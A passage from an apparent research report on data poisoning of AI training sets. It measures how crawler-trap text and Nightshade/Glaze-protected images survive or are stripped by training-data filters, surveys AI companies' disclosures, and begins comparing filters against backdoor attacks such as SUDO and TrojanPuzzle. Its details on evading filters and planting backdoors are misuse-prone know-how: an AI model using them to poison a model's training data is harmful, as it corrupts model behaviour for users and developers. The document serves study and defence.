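Iocaine's pages fail because they contain almost no article text. FineWeb's extraction software, which discards menus and lists of links, found no main text in 1,999 of the 2,000 pages.

Almost all Nepenthes pages pass the Gopher quality rules, because they contain paragraphs and because a Markov chain trained on real prose produces normal proportions of long words, symbols and common words such as "the". FineWeb's own additional rules, C4's punctuation rule and DCLM-baseline's classifier each remove most of these pages.

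A perplexity filter, which discards text that a language model predicts poorly, would catch nearly all of this nonsense. In a separate test, only 1.2% of the book-based pages and 1.1% of the web-based ones passed such a filter after extraction. None of the four pipelines includes one. In tests by Li and colleagues, perplexity filtering raised a small model's average benchmark score from 27.5 to 29.0, while their classifier raised it to 30.2. But a perplexity filter would not help against Poison Fountain, whose text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for FineWeb. The filter would rate the false text as more predictable than real web pages.

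Page layout can affect whether a page survives filtering more than its text does. The blogger's self-built trap also serves Markov-chain text, yet well over half of its archived pages survived FineWeb and C4. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt its page format, filled it with text from their own Markov chain and changed one formatting property at a time. The survival rate ranged from 0.0% to 91.9% under FineWeb and from 7.4% to 49.2% under C4. Some changes had a large effect in one pipeline and none in another.

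These rules have little to do with meaning. For example, C4 rejected about half of the rebuilt pages because their source, a 19th-century scientific work, discusses sexual selection and so contains words on C4's list of obscenities.

The low survival rates for Nepenthes and Iocaine therefore apply to the page formats those tools used when Zhang and colleagues tested them. An update to either tool, made for an unrelated reason, could raise or lower its rate considerably.

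### Duplicate removal

FineWeb estimates how much text two pages share by comparing their overlapping five-word sequences. It treats pages that are at least about 75% similar as duplicates and keeps one from each group. This works well against a trap that reuses its pages, such as the blogger's.

Duplicate removal works by matching copies, and text that a tool has newly generated has no earlier copy to match. It would have caught only 16 of the 525 pages that Common Crawl captured from the Nepenthes maze and Poison Fountain in the first half of 2026.

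FineWeb also removes duplicates only within each monthly crawl. Penedo and colleagues first tried removing them across all 96 crawls, which discarded up to 90% of the oldest data. In one old crawl they examined, the 10% they kept was worse than the 90% they removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Comparing pages only within each crawl improved the dataset, but a trap page captured in six different months could enter it six times.

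### Trained quality classifiers

Trained classifiers are not necessarily better than fixed rules at finding false text, because they learn from examples of good and ordinary pages rather than true and false ones. To build FineWeb-Edu, an educational subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had a language model score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They used most of those scores to train a small classifier, which then scored all of FineWeb.

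Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's text scored an average of 1.21 on a FineWeb-Edu classifier, slightly above the 1.14 average for FineWeb documents. The errors in the text therefore did not lower its average score below that of ordinary pages. A page needs a score of 3 to enter FineWeb-Edu, and we can't tell from the averages how much of either group would get in.

More worryingly, DCLM-baseline's classifier rated 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text above the threshold for keeping a page, compared with 11.2% of genuine English pages from the raw crawl. It also rated 89.7% of Iocaine's output above the threshold, although that output is little more than strings of words. In the full pipeline, earlier filters removed all of Iocaine's pages before they reached the classifier, and probably most of the documentation-like text that the classifier would have scored highly.

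Li and colleagues trained this classifier to distinguish random web pages from examples of good text, which were answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms. The classifier relies on individual words and pairs of neighbouring words, so it can recognise the vocabulary of an explanation but cannot follow the argument. A Markov chain copies its word pairs from real text, which may be why Nepenthes's pages passed about as often as real English pages did.

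Other work supports the view that such classifiers reward style. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that rephrasing a document could raise its educational score. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) attributes the benefit of these classifiers partly to the bad pages they remove, since the pages they keep are not especially close to the good examples. The classifiers are therefore useful against spam and gibberish, but a fluent false report resembles neither. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), which describes another pipeline, acknowledges that the pipeline does not check facts and may keep misinformation.

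### Checking whether the content is correct

Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers verify factual claims, imported functions and the behaviour of programs. A language model could do some of this, but the best of the six they tested would have discarded a lot of good material. That model, Kimi-K2, labelled 59.6% of the hand-checked documents as defective. Its overall accuracy was about 80%, which implies that it found about 79% of the defective documents and wrongly flagged about 18% of the sound ones. If it made mistakes at the same rate on ordinary web pages, a developer would lose nearly a fifth of the accurate pages to remove a tiny amount of poison. A stronger model would presumably do better.

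Filtering also takes a lot of computing time. Running FineWeb-Edu's small classifier over 15 trillion tokens took 6,000 hours of processing on H100 graphics chips. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes the development of a language model, puts the time needed to run a classifier with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than Kimi-K2, over its whole corpus at more than 200,000 hours. That classifier selects useful factual documents but does not check whether they are true.

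AliceAI's developers cut the cost of filtering more than tenfold by using cheaper filters first and the large classifier only on what remained, while keeping about 95% of the relevant documents. This approach is less promising for finding false text, because fluent errors give a cheap first filter few signs of which pages to send on. A developer could instead check only the most influential documents. For example, FineWeb-Edu contains less than a tenth of FineWeb's tokens, so checking it would cost correspondingly less.

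Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, but the pages still need checking. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* reports that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

The obvious way to check code is to run it. *Pareto Optimal Code Generation* (2025) notes that testing code from a whole repository means setting up its software environment and running its tests for each candidate, which can take more resources than any other step. Such testing can also exclude most of the material. *SWE-Next* (2026) took changes from popular Python projects and kept only those that improved the results of the projects' own tests. Of the candidates, 74.5% made no improvement and 23.3% failed during setup or testing, leaving about 2%. A developer looking only for broken code could be less strict, since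 a change can be correct without improving any test result. However, a single file from Poison Fountain may come without tests.

Developers with more computing power may also see less need to filter. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that filtering mattered less as researchers used more computation for training, although only for a basic form of pretraining. According to the paper, models trained on unfiltered data might still learn inaccuracies in rare cases. False claims about an obscure subject, with few accurate pages to contradict them, could be one of those cases.

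### Checking where the content came from

Filtering by source avoids having to judge each document. Pipelines such as FineWeb's already block pages by web address, so adding the known addresses of crawler traps and poisoned text feeds would take almost no extra work. Zhang and colleagues suggest finding these addresses through public disclosures, since Reddit users had disclosed all three endpoints the team found in Common Crawl.

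However, such a list would have missed the Iocaine developer's two sites, and it would miss any website that forwards crawlers to Poison Fountain without announcing it.

A developer could go further and accept only sources that other people trust. The GPT-2 dataset, for example, included only web pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with a score of at least 3. This approach excludes many good pages that nobody has recommended, and it does not necessarily produce a better model. When Li and colleagues kept only the top 20% of pages by PageRank, a measure based on links from other pages, a small model's average benchmark score fell from 27.5 to 26.1. Requiring code repositories to have a minimum age or number of users would probably exclude newly uploaded poison, but also much genuine work by little-known programmers.

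A developer who blocks a site that sends every crawler to Poison Fountain loses no real pages, because the crawler never receives them. Blocking the site also keeps its owner's work out of the training data, which is what many owners wanted.

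## Can image pipelines detect or neutralise protected images?

Developers can detect protected images very reliably if they train a detector on the output of the public tools. General-purpose filters found fewer than half of Nightshade's images. Several research teams have also removed protection from images, but removal is less reliable than detection, and most published tests used Glaze or a similar tool, Mist.

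### The defences that Nightshade's makers tried

Shan and colleagues tested five defences against Nightshade, assuming that the developer knew how the tool worked and had a copy of the model it used to compute its changes. They made 300 poison samples for each concept. The table shows four of the defences. Three of these are detectors, each with a false positive rate of 10%.

| Defence | Poison samples found | Fall in the attack's success |
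|---|---|---|
| Remove images with high training loss | 47% | Less than 5% |
| Remove images that match their captions poorly | 47% | Less than 4% |
| Look for unusual gradients | Less than 32% | – |
| Write new captions for all images | – | Less than 6% |

Training loss measures how far a model's prediction is from a training sample. A dog picture with features close to a cat's should have a high loss, because a clean model given the word "dog" predicts something else. But many ordinary web images also have a high loss, since their captions are vague or their subjects unusual. Shan and colleagues expected that discarding these ordinary images would harm the model.

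Removing almost half of the poison had little effect because more than enough remained. The model trained from scratch had an average of about 2,260 clean images related to each concept. Nightshade needs about 2% as many poisoned images, or 45, and the filter left 159.

The same filter would matter more if artists had posted only just enough protected images. In the earlier example of an obscure dog breed with 5,000 clean pictures, 100 protected images would be enough for the attack to work. The filter would leave 53 of them and 4,500 clean pictures, and the attack would then need 90. To have 90 left after filtering, artists would have to post about 170.

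Caption matching found 89% of crudely mislabelled images but did much worse on Nightshade. A matching model relies on broad features, such as whether the picture contains a dog. Nightshade tunes its changes to an image generator's feature extractor, which keeps more fine detail. The matching model therefore still detects the dog named in the caption.

Replacing the captions fails for the same reason. BLIP, the captioning program in the test, often named the poisoned concept or something related to it, which recreates the harmful pairing of the word "dog" with features close to a cat's. Newer datasets such as MONET also use machine-written captions, which probably give little protection against Nightshade on their own.

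A gradient describes how a training sample would change the model's parameters. Poisoned images might push the parameters in an unusual direction, but many clean images do too. Only 1% of the images in this test were poisoned, so a detector with these rates would flag at least 30 clean images for each poisoned one.

The fifth defence checks for a sudden increase in images of one concept, but normal variation hides such an increase. When the researchers repeatedly drew pairs of random subsets from LAION-5B, a public dataset of captioned images, more than 19% of concepts differed in frequency by over 30% between the two subsets. Adding 300 poison samples changed the frequency of most concepts by less than 30%.

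None of these defences involved training a detector on Nightshade images. Shan and colleagues thought a customised matching model might do better, but left that for future work.

### How LightShed detects protection

*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on protected images. Anyone can download the protection tools, so the researchers could run them on ordinary pictures and produce as many examples as they needed. Subtracting the original picture from its protected version gives the exact change, δ, that the tool made. A neural network can then learn to estimate δ from a protected image alone.

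Martin and colleagues explain how LightShed uses this estimate. The network suppresses the picture's content and produces a map of the suspected change. LightShed then calculates the map's entropy, a measure of how varied its values are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the map's pixels with value i. A blank map has an entropy of 0. If half the pixels are 0, a quarter are +1 and a quarter are −1, the entropy is 1.5. An unprotected picture should produce a nearly blank map, so LightShed flags any picture whose map has entropy above a set threshold.

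LightShed cleans a flagged picture by subtracting the map from it. Suppose Nightshade raised one pixel's value from 120 to 126. If the network estimates a change of 5, the cleaned pixel's value will be 121, close to the original.

In tests, LightShed flagged 99.98% of Nightshade images and no clean images. Its false positive rate on the web may still be above zero. If a test flagged none of 10,000 clean images, for example, the true rate could be as high as about 0.03%. Even that rate would make a count of protected images unreliable, but a developer who only wanted to exclude them could easily tolerate losing so few clean images.

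Foerster and colleagues also report that LightShed works against Glaze and several other tools, and that a single network can recognise changes made by different tools. Martin and colleagues report that LightShed still works when an artist has combined tools or moderately processed the protected image.

Combining protection tools may make detection easier. When Martin and colleagues applied both Glaze and Nightshade to the same pictures, the detectable pattern became stronger. Mignon Zakuga, an illustrator who runs each piece through Nightshade and then Glaze, may be making her work easier to detect. The evidence is weak, though, because Martin and colleagues used only nine original pictures in their main analysis.

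Removing an image's protection requires a more accurate estimate of the protection than detecting it does. A rough estimate can be enough to flag the image, but subtracting that estimate leaves some of the protection in place and can add new errors. This may explain why LightShed did poorly in a later test by Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, which shares an author with *LightShed*.

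Researchers protected 100 cat pictures with Mist and cleaned them with a LightShed network trained for use against Mist. They then used small groups of the cleaned pictures to teach an image generator a new word for "cat", and asked people to judge its output. Raters preferred images based on unprotected pictures to those based on cleaned pictures in more than 85% of comparisons. However, they showed no significant preference for images based on unprotected pictures over those based on uncleaned, Mist-protected pictures. LightShed's low ratings may therefore be due more to damage from the cleaning than to any remaining protection.

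### Why access to the tool matters

Shan and colleagues had also assumed that the developer knew how Nightshade worked. LightShed's advantage came from training on examples of Nightshade's output, which a developer can produce without knowing how the tool works.

Keeping the source code closed, as Glaze's makers do, does not prevent others from removing the protection. *BridgePure* describes a cleaning method that requires the ability to run the protection tool, but not access to its code. It also needs a few unprotected pictures similar to the protected ones. These could be works that an artist posted before adopting the tool, or photographs of paintings in a gallery. Glaze does not check who owns a picture, so anyone can run another artist's work through it and compare the results.

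With a small number of such pairs, BridgePure made protected datasets almost as useful for training image classifiers as the originals. It also outperformed earlier cleaning methods in tests of style imitation, although its test on Glaze covered only 20 paintings.

*GLEAN* took the same approach with far more examples, training a network on 100,000 pictures generated with Stable Diffusion and protected with various versions of Glaze. Its developers then fine-tuned an image generator on works by Doré, Rembrandt and Van Gogh, and 20 volunteers chose between the resulting imitations. Depending on the artist, the volunteers preferred imitations based on cleaned pictures 36 to 43% of the time, those based on the originals 41 to 51% of the time, and those based on protected versions 9 to 20% of the time.

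Glaze's makers slowed this work down. GLEAN's developers could not run Glaze's desktop program from a command line, and they estimated that protecting a large collection of paintings by human artists would take four to seven months on one graphics card, so they used generated pictures instead. An AI company with many computers would have less difficulty.

Updating a tool only partly helps, because a developer can download the new version and generate new examples. Martin and colleagues suggest exploring changes that are less regular and vary more across the picture. Such changes could be harder for a network to learn, but artists would still have to accept how they look. Developers have no similar source of examples if someone plants a backdoor with a private method.

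### Removing protection with ordinary software

Developers can also weaken protection without any examples from the tool. Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, showed this with techniques that included ordinary image-upscaling software. The University of Chicago group that makes Glaze acknowledged that the upscaling attack had "significant results" against Glaze 1.1, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. Martin and colleagues reported that in some cases people could not reliably distinguish cleaned results from unprotected originals.

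Upscaling and editing models are trained on huge numbers of clean pictures, so when one redraws a protected picture, it tends to replace the protection tool's small, unusual changes with normal-looking detail. Compressing the picture is less effective at removing the protection. Martin and colleagues note that Glaze keeps some of its effect after compression and moderate resizing.

The results also depend on the type of art, because the changes are easier to separate from flat colours than from rough textures, which help to hide them. This puts cartoonists at a disadvantage, and Glaze's marks are also most visible in their work.

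Glaze's makers released version 2.1 to resist the upscaling attack. In a University of Chicago note, they say that it protects better than earlier versions and that the attack's effect varies a lot between artists. They also acknowledge that the attackers' own code produced better pictures than the version of the attack they had first built for their tests. Version 2.1 did not end the problem, since GLEAN's training images included some protected with it. Glaze 2.2 has since added support for newer graphics cards.

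Pleimling and colleagues tested newer, general-purpose image models, including FLUX and OpenAI's GPT-4o, against six protection schemes. The schemes included watermarks and tools for protecting photographs of faces, but not Glaze or Nightshade. The most relevant test used 19 Van Gogh pictures protected with Mist. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on different versions of these pictures, then used a classifier to judge the style of the images the model produced.

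| Training pictures | Van Gogh among the classifier's top three styles |
|---|---|
| Protected with Mist | 1.3% |
| Cleaned with INSIGHT, a specialised method | 48.2% |
| Cleaned with FLUX | 74.6% |

Cleaning clearly weakened Mist, but it is harder to say how completely. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the images in the FLUX test, and the comparison includes no score for unprotected pictures.

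The choice of painter also limits what this test can show. According to *GLEAN*, Glaze's makers objected to an earlier cleaning method, IMPRESS, partly because it worked less well on non-historical styles. Image generators can already imitate Van Gogh's style, so they may rely less on the cleaned pictures than they would for an unfamiliar living artist. GLEAN's own tests have the same limitation.

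Better image models will probably make cleaning easier. Pleimling and colleagues found that larger and more advanced models generally removed protection more effectively. They also tried to redesign two of the protection schemes to withstand cleaning. One scheme protects photographs of faces, and cleaning still succeeded on 83% of the 17 pictures tested with its redesign. The redesign of the other, which helps owners trace misuse of their pictures, failed completely.

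Neither of these studies tested Nightshade, but it also depends on small pixel changes, so ordinary software would probably weaken it. This would be much more work for the developer of a base model than for a person imitating one artist, who can clean a few dozen pictures. The developer would have to redraw every picture in the dataset or first find the protected ones.

### The makers' reply

When Nightshade's makers released the tool in January 2024, they warned that it was unlikely to remain effective over long periods because AI companies would find ways around it, MediaNama reported. They present it as a deterrent, arguing that any detector has to process millions or billions of images, which makes training on unlicensed work more expensive.

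The computation needed to run a detector may not deter developers much. Assuming a detector could check 100 images a second on one graphics chip, it would need about 8,000 hours to check the 2.9 billion raw pairs that MONET's builders started with. That is not much more than FineWeb-Edu's developers used to run their quality classifier. A developer could also check only the images that passed every other filter. At the same speed, 100 million images would take less than 300 hours.

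The makers also argue, as Shan did to Keegan, that Nightshade works as a "do-not-train" filter if a developer detects a protected image and drops it. This seems right in that case, and even LightShed's near-perfect detection could then give artists what they want. But a developer could instead use LightShed to clean the image and keep it.

Foerster and colleagues say they developed LightShed to encourage better protection. The University of Cambridge quotes one of them, Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, as calling it "a chance to co-evolve defenses". LightShed's project page offers the code only on request, for research use. This makes casual misuse harder, but a well-funded developer could build a similar system from the published description.

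### Dropping, cleaning or ignoring protected images

For artists who do not want AI companies to train on their work, the best of the three outcomes is for the developer to drop the protected images. This is only a partial remedy, because the developer may still have older, unprotected copies or copies that other people have posted. Artists also have no way to check what the developer did.

A developer would usually lose very little by dropping protected images. At the lower of the earlier illustrative estimates, they would be only 0.004% of MONET's raw pairs. The loss would be more noticeable for a rare subject or style if many of the people who draw it use Nightshade. But the poison is also most likely to work in those cases, so a developer would have more reason to remove it.

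Cleaning removes a picture's protection but keeps the picture in the dataset. It makes most sense for someone who wants to imitate a particular artist, because they may have only 20 pictures and need to keep them. The developer of a base model can drop a protected picture of a dog and find others. The do-not-train argument therefore works better for Nightshade, which targets base models, than for Glaze.

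Cleaned pictures can also be poor substitutes for the originals. In the Van Gogh test, Pleimling and colleagues measured how closely each version matched the unprotected picture, on a scale where 1 means identical. The protected pictures scored 0.81 and those cleaned with FLUX scored 0.43, so cleaning left the pictures less like the originals than Mist had. GLEAN sometimes removed real features of an artwork, such as wrinkles and paint texture, along with Glaze's changes.

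In the cat test, raters judged more than 80% of the images based on pictures cleaned with GPT-4o to be better depictions of a cat than those based on unprotected pictures. This suggests that GPT-4o did more than restore the originals and may have redrawn them as more typical cats. Redrawing them this way could be useful for teaching a model about cats, but less so for copying one illustrator's style. It would also add partly machine-made pictures to the training data, and some developers, including Z-Image's, try to filter out AI-generated images.

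Ignoring protected images takes no initial effort and is reasonable if they are rare and spread over many concepts, because no concept is then likely to have enough poisoned images to affect the model noticeably. The artist's work still enters the training data, and the protection has little effect unless enough other people have altered pictures of the same concept in a similar way.

A successful attack is hard for the developer to undo. Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept in Stable Diffusion 2 with 500 samples and then trained the model on 200,000 additional clean images, but the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. They argue that a developer has few options beyond returning to an earlier version of the model, which would mean losing whatever it had learned since.

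A developer about to train a new model could instead choose a feature extractor that small pixel changes barely affect. Nightshade mostly failed against such an extractor in the outside test described earlier. The developer would not need to detect or clean any images, and the protected work would remain in the training data.

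## What do AI companies disclose about their response?

AI companies publish policies on crawling and general descriptions of their training data, but very little about protest poisoning. None appears to have reported how many poisoned pages or protected images it collects, or how many its filters remove. Zhang and colleagues relied on Common Crawl for their measurements because AI companies don't disclose what their crawlers fetch or what they store.

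Companies may have defences that they don't disclose. A detailed description of a filter could help people get around it, and companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, write that AI firms lobby against disclosure laws by arguing that these laws violate trade secrets and free speech. But a company could report how much poisoned data it had removed without explaining its methods.

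### Direct responses to the tools

The Register reported on Poison Fountain on 11 January 2026, and Futurism summarised the report the next day. Futurism quoted an unnamed project member but no AI company, and left open whether companies could easily filter out the material. People who follow the tools disagree about whether filters would catch it. Zhang and colleagues found 43 Reddit threads with testable claims about the output of text and code tools. In 11 threads, people asserted that the output passes training-data filters, and in 16 they expected the filters to remove it.

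OpenAI has responded to the image tools Glaze and Nightshade only in general terms. 80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"* relays the response from a November 2024 article in MIT Technology Review. The magazine contacted the makers of DALL-E, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, and only OpenAI, which makes DALL-E, replied. Its spokesperson did not discuss poisoning directly but described continuing efforts to become "more robust against this type of abuse".

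The word "abuse" is weak evidence that the tools work, although 80 Level took it as a sign that they do. A company may object to a tool that has no effect on its models, or prepare for one that might affect them later. The spokesperson did not describe a method or give any results.

Ben Zhao, of the Chicago group behind both image tools, told UChicago News in *Fighting Back Against AI Piracy* that AI companies "can train on whatever they want". In March 2025, Bruce Schneier predicted in *AI Data Poisoning* that crawlers would become stealthier and that their operators would get better at filtering out generated decoy pages. Outsiders cannot tell from company statements whether this has happened.

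### OpenAI's training summary

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2 September 2026) covers one of the company's most capable models.

OpenAI says its crawler, GPTBot, respects robots.txt and does not try to get past paywalls or passwords. The company also says it takes steps to apply sites' GPTBot restrictions to public datasets that other people collected. Without those steps, content from a site that blocks only GPTBot could still enter the training data through Common Crawl, which OpenAI lists as a source.

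OpenAI describes quality filtering, duplicate removal and safety filtering. To remove illegal content, it may use keyword rules, classifiers and hashes. Any of these methods might also catch some protest material, but OpenAI doesn't mention poisoning or explain how it judges quality. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2 EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content*, which covers an earlier model, describes the filtering of public datasets in the same words, so the passage doesn't show whether the company changed its filters between the two models.

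OpenAI reports no measured results for these filters. It gives the size of the training data only as more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images. These bands come from the EU's template and are very broad. Maynard, a blogger who compared 11 summaries in July 2026, noted that a three-billion-parameter model fell into the same top band for text as GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

GPTBot collected data for GPT-6 Astra until about May 2026, more than a year after the release of Nepenthes and Iocaine and at least four months after Poison Fountain's launch. The crawler could therefore have collected output from all three tools.

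The summary also does little to show whether OpenAI used data from a particular site. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the template requires developers to list the websites that supplied the most data. OpenAI instead lists categories such as "legal and government resources".

Litigation has produced more specific information. *当“AI饲料”，我都被AI嫌弃了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes internal records that a New York court unsealed in September in the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI and Microsoft. According to the article, OpenAI's training datasets contained 91,692 copies of works from three news publishers, and one dataset derived from Common Crawl held more than two million documents from nytimes.com. Researchers would need counts like these for individual sites to trace protest material.

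The article also reports that an OpenAI researcher told the company's president, Greg Brockman, that he had a way around the newspaper's paywall, and that Brockman replied approvingly. The exchange illustrates why a stated policy is not enough to establish what a company has done. However, the two men built WebText, an early OpenAI dataset, so the exchange may be years old and does not show that the company breaks its present policy.

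### Other companies

Anthropic's stated policy is similar. The company's *Model Training Notice* says that its crawler, ClaudeBot, follows robots.txt and does not open password-protected pages or bypass CAPTCHAs, the tests that sites use to tell people from bots. The notice also lists the kinds of data sources Anthropic uses, including datasets it buys. California's AB 2013 requires developers to disclose information about training data, but Model Republic's *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* criticises the law for not requiring them to describe their filtering steps.

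Google lets website owners refuse AI training by adding the name Google-Extended to robots.txt. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti cite two outside studies from 2025 that found the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed robots.txt.

Anthropic, Google and Meta have contributed to public research on poisoning. Anthropic researchers worked with Souly and colleagues on the study of backdoors planted with 250 documents, Google researchers worked with Carlini and colleagues on the expired-domain study, and Meta researchers helped test whether poison from pretraining persists in finished chatbots. These studies measured attacks on test models and public datasets, not how well the companies' own filters work.

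Stability AI did not reply to MIT Technology Review, although the Chicago group had told the company about Nightshade before publication. Stability AI does not appear to have published a method for handling protected images or any measured results on them.

Among Chinese developers, Alibaba has described its image filters in some detail in its reports on Qwen-Image and Z-Image. These filters could affect protected images, but Alibaba has not reported testing whether they do. DeepSeek, ByteDance, Tencent and MiniMax have published EU summaries.

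Disclosure has improved since 2025. After Google released Gemini 3 that November, Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* complained that OpenAI, Google and Mistral had published only brief passages about training data, far short of the EU template. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries. The lab grades them from A+ to F, and these are some of its results:

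| Developer and model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Pleias, Baguettotron and Monad | A+ | A+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | A | A+ |
| Black Forest Labs, FLUX.3 | B | C |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| Tencent, Hy3 | C+ | C |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 | C | D+ |
| Meta, Muse Spark | C | D+ |
| ByteDance, Seed 2.0 Pro | C | D+ |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-V4 | D+ | D+ |
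| Midjourney, image and video models | D | D+ |

The grades apply only to the summaries, not to how well the developers filter their data. The lab also names 46 models that it believes need a summary but for which it could not find one. Neither Stability AI nor Alibaba appears on any of its lists.

### Obeying crawl restrictions

A company's simplest defence against some protest material is to stay off sites that disallow its crawler. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, a plugin for forum software, adds hidden links to poisoned pages. By default, it also uses robots.txt to tell crawlers not to visit those pages, so a crawler that obeys will not collect them.

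Relying on robots.txt does not work everywhere. Zhang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's own server returns generated text even in response to requests for robots.txt, so crawlers receive no instruction to stay away. Artists who post protected images on a large art site may also have no control over the site's robots.txt file.

Restrictions have become more common since 2023. In August and September 2025, about a tenth of the million most visited sites blocked GPTBot completely, 9.1% blocked ClaudeBot and 8.9% blocked Google-Extended. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 34.2% of 3,668 news outlets blocked GPTBot. Many site owners also use stronger measures than robots.txt. By July 2025, more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers.

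Macpherson and Tumadóttir cite a report by TollBit, a company that monitors bots, that 30% of all web scrapes violate robots.txt. This is compatible with the two studies that found compliance, because those examined the declared crawlers of a few large organisations, while TollBit's figure covers scraping more generally. Some scrapers hide who operates them, which makes violations hard to attribute.

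Even a company that obeys robots.txt may acquire a blocked site's text another way. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training data and a separate agent, ChatGPT-User, to open pages that users ask about. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that if a site blocks only GPTBot, its text could still appear in a user's conversation. OpenAI says in its summary that it may train on conversations, depending on users' settings, but doesn't explain what happens to web pages inside them. A poisoned page could presumably enter the training data the same way.

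Obeying websites' crawling restrictions also changes what data remains for training. Of the news outlets that Media Bias/Fact Check rates highly for factual reporting, 55.4% block GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those it rates low. Between the 2020 and 2025 crawls in FineWeb, the share of tokens from the highly rated outlets fell from an already small 0.46% to 0.26%, though blocking may not be the only cause. If accurate reporting on an obscure subject disappears from the training data, there will be less to contradict a false page about it.

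The overall quality of FineWeb does not seem to have declined. The share of its text that qualified for the educational subset rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% afterwards. This is only mildly reassuring, because the classifier that selects the subset does not check facts.

### Blocklists and other sources of data

OpenAI uses the US Trade Representative's list of notorious piracy markets to help decide which domains to exclude. It could also exclude known crawler traps and poisoned text feeds by name, but it has not said whether it does.

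A licence gives a company a more reliable source because the publisher can deliver its articles directly, without a crawler. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that several newspapers, including the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde, allowed OpenAI's crawlers while blocking others, which the researchers attribute to licensing agreements. OpenAI says it does not seek partnerships solely for publicly available data, so these deals supplement its web crawl.

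AI companies have also begun buying printed books in very large numbers, as Landymore reported in July 2026 in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*. Single orders range from 1,000 to a million copies, according to 钛媒体's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese article from the same month. A book printed before 2023 cannot contain output from any of the protest tools, but there is no evidence that companies buy old books for that reason.

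Companies can also generate training data themselves. OpenAI used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to produce some of the data for GPT-6 Astra. It also used specialised models, some from third parties, for purposes such as adding material in subjects and languages where little exists. OpenAI does not say that it rewrites web pages, a method that preserved most planted false claims in the test described earlier. A model that has learned an error could also repeat it in the text it generates.

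One response is to block certain requests, which leaves the training data unchanged. After a ChatGPT image model produced many pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli in 2025, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists, according to an article from the University of Texas at San Antonio (UTSA). This partly addresses the complaint that led artists to use Glaze, and it helps artists who have never used a protection tool. But it applies only to OpenAI's service and cannot stop someone from fine-tuning an open model on an artist's work.

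### Who bears the cost

Protesters are mostly angry at large AI companies, but poisoned data may be harder for open and academic developers to deal with. These developers depend more on public web data, and they publish their pipelines, so anyone can test whether a page would pass their filters. That openness also let Zhang and colleagues measure how often poisoned data survives filtering. A large company can keep its filters private, which makes them harder to study.

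Large companies can also afford more checking. AliceAI's developers estimated that running a large classifier over their corpus would take 200,000 hours of chip time, which would cost about $400,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. A leading AI company could easily pay this, but it might exceed a university laboratory's budget for an entire model. The difference may be smaller for protected images, because a detector like LightShed could be much cheaper to run.

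Crawl restrictions widen the gap. More than 20% of the FineWeb-Edu tokens that Common Crawl collected before 2024 came from pages that now block its crawler. An open developer who applied today's restrictions to older data would lose that text, while a company with enough money could license some of it. Macpherson and Tumadóttir, whose organisations campaign for open access to knowledge, argue that such deals may benefit large developers and publishers while shutting out everyone else.

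Website owners also have to do some of the work. Anthropic uses three bots, for training, search and users' requests, and owners have to set rules for each. PPC Land's *Anthropic clarifies what its three web crawlers do* quotes the company's warning that blocking the bots' internet addresses may not guarantee a lasting opt-out, because it also stops them from reading robots.txt.

Stricter disclosure laws could worsen the imbalance between developers. In a June 2026 Techdirt article, Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, opposed a California bill that would require developers to list the copyrighted works they train on. He argued that the necessary information often does not exist and that the bill would entrench the largest companies. The EU's summary requirement is much lighter, and several of the summaries that the AI Accountability Lab graded highest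 came from small companies and public institutions.

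## Do the same filters catch malicious backdoors?

Ordinary text filters remove backdoor samples at almost the same rate as clean text. Image filters do much better on published attacks, but the most effective filters are not the ones a developer would build to find Glaze or Nightshade images.

Each filter catches backdoor samples only if they have the property it checks for, such as a particular layout, wording or web address. Filters remove much protest text because of its form, but a backdoor sample needs only a trigger and a planted response and can otherwise be normal.

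### Surface quality rules

Zhang and colleagues made the most direct comparison by running both protest material and the poison from three published attacks through the same filters. Earlier research had shown that all three attacks change a model's behaviour. One adds a rare word to film reviews to mislead a text classifier. Another, TrojanPuzzle, targets code-completion models. The third, SUDO, poisons the preference data that developers use to make a chatbot safe, so that a trigger unlocks harmful answers.

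The researchers paired each poisoned document with its clean original, so any difference in how often the two versions passed the filters came from the poison, not the subject or style.

| Attack | Pairs | Difference under individual filters | Difference under whole pipelines |
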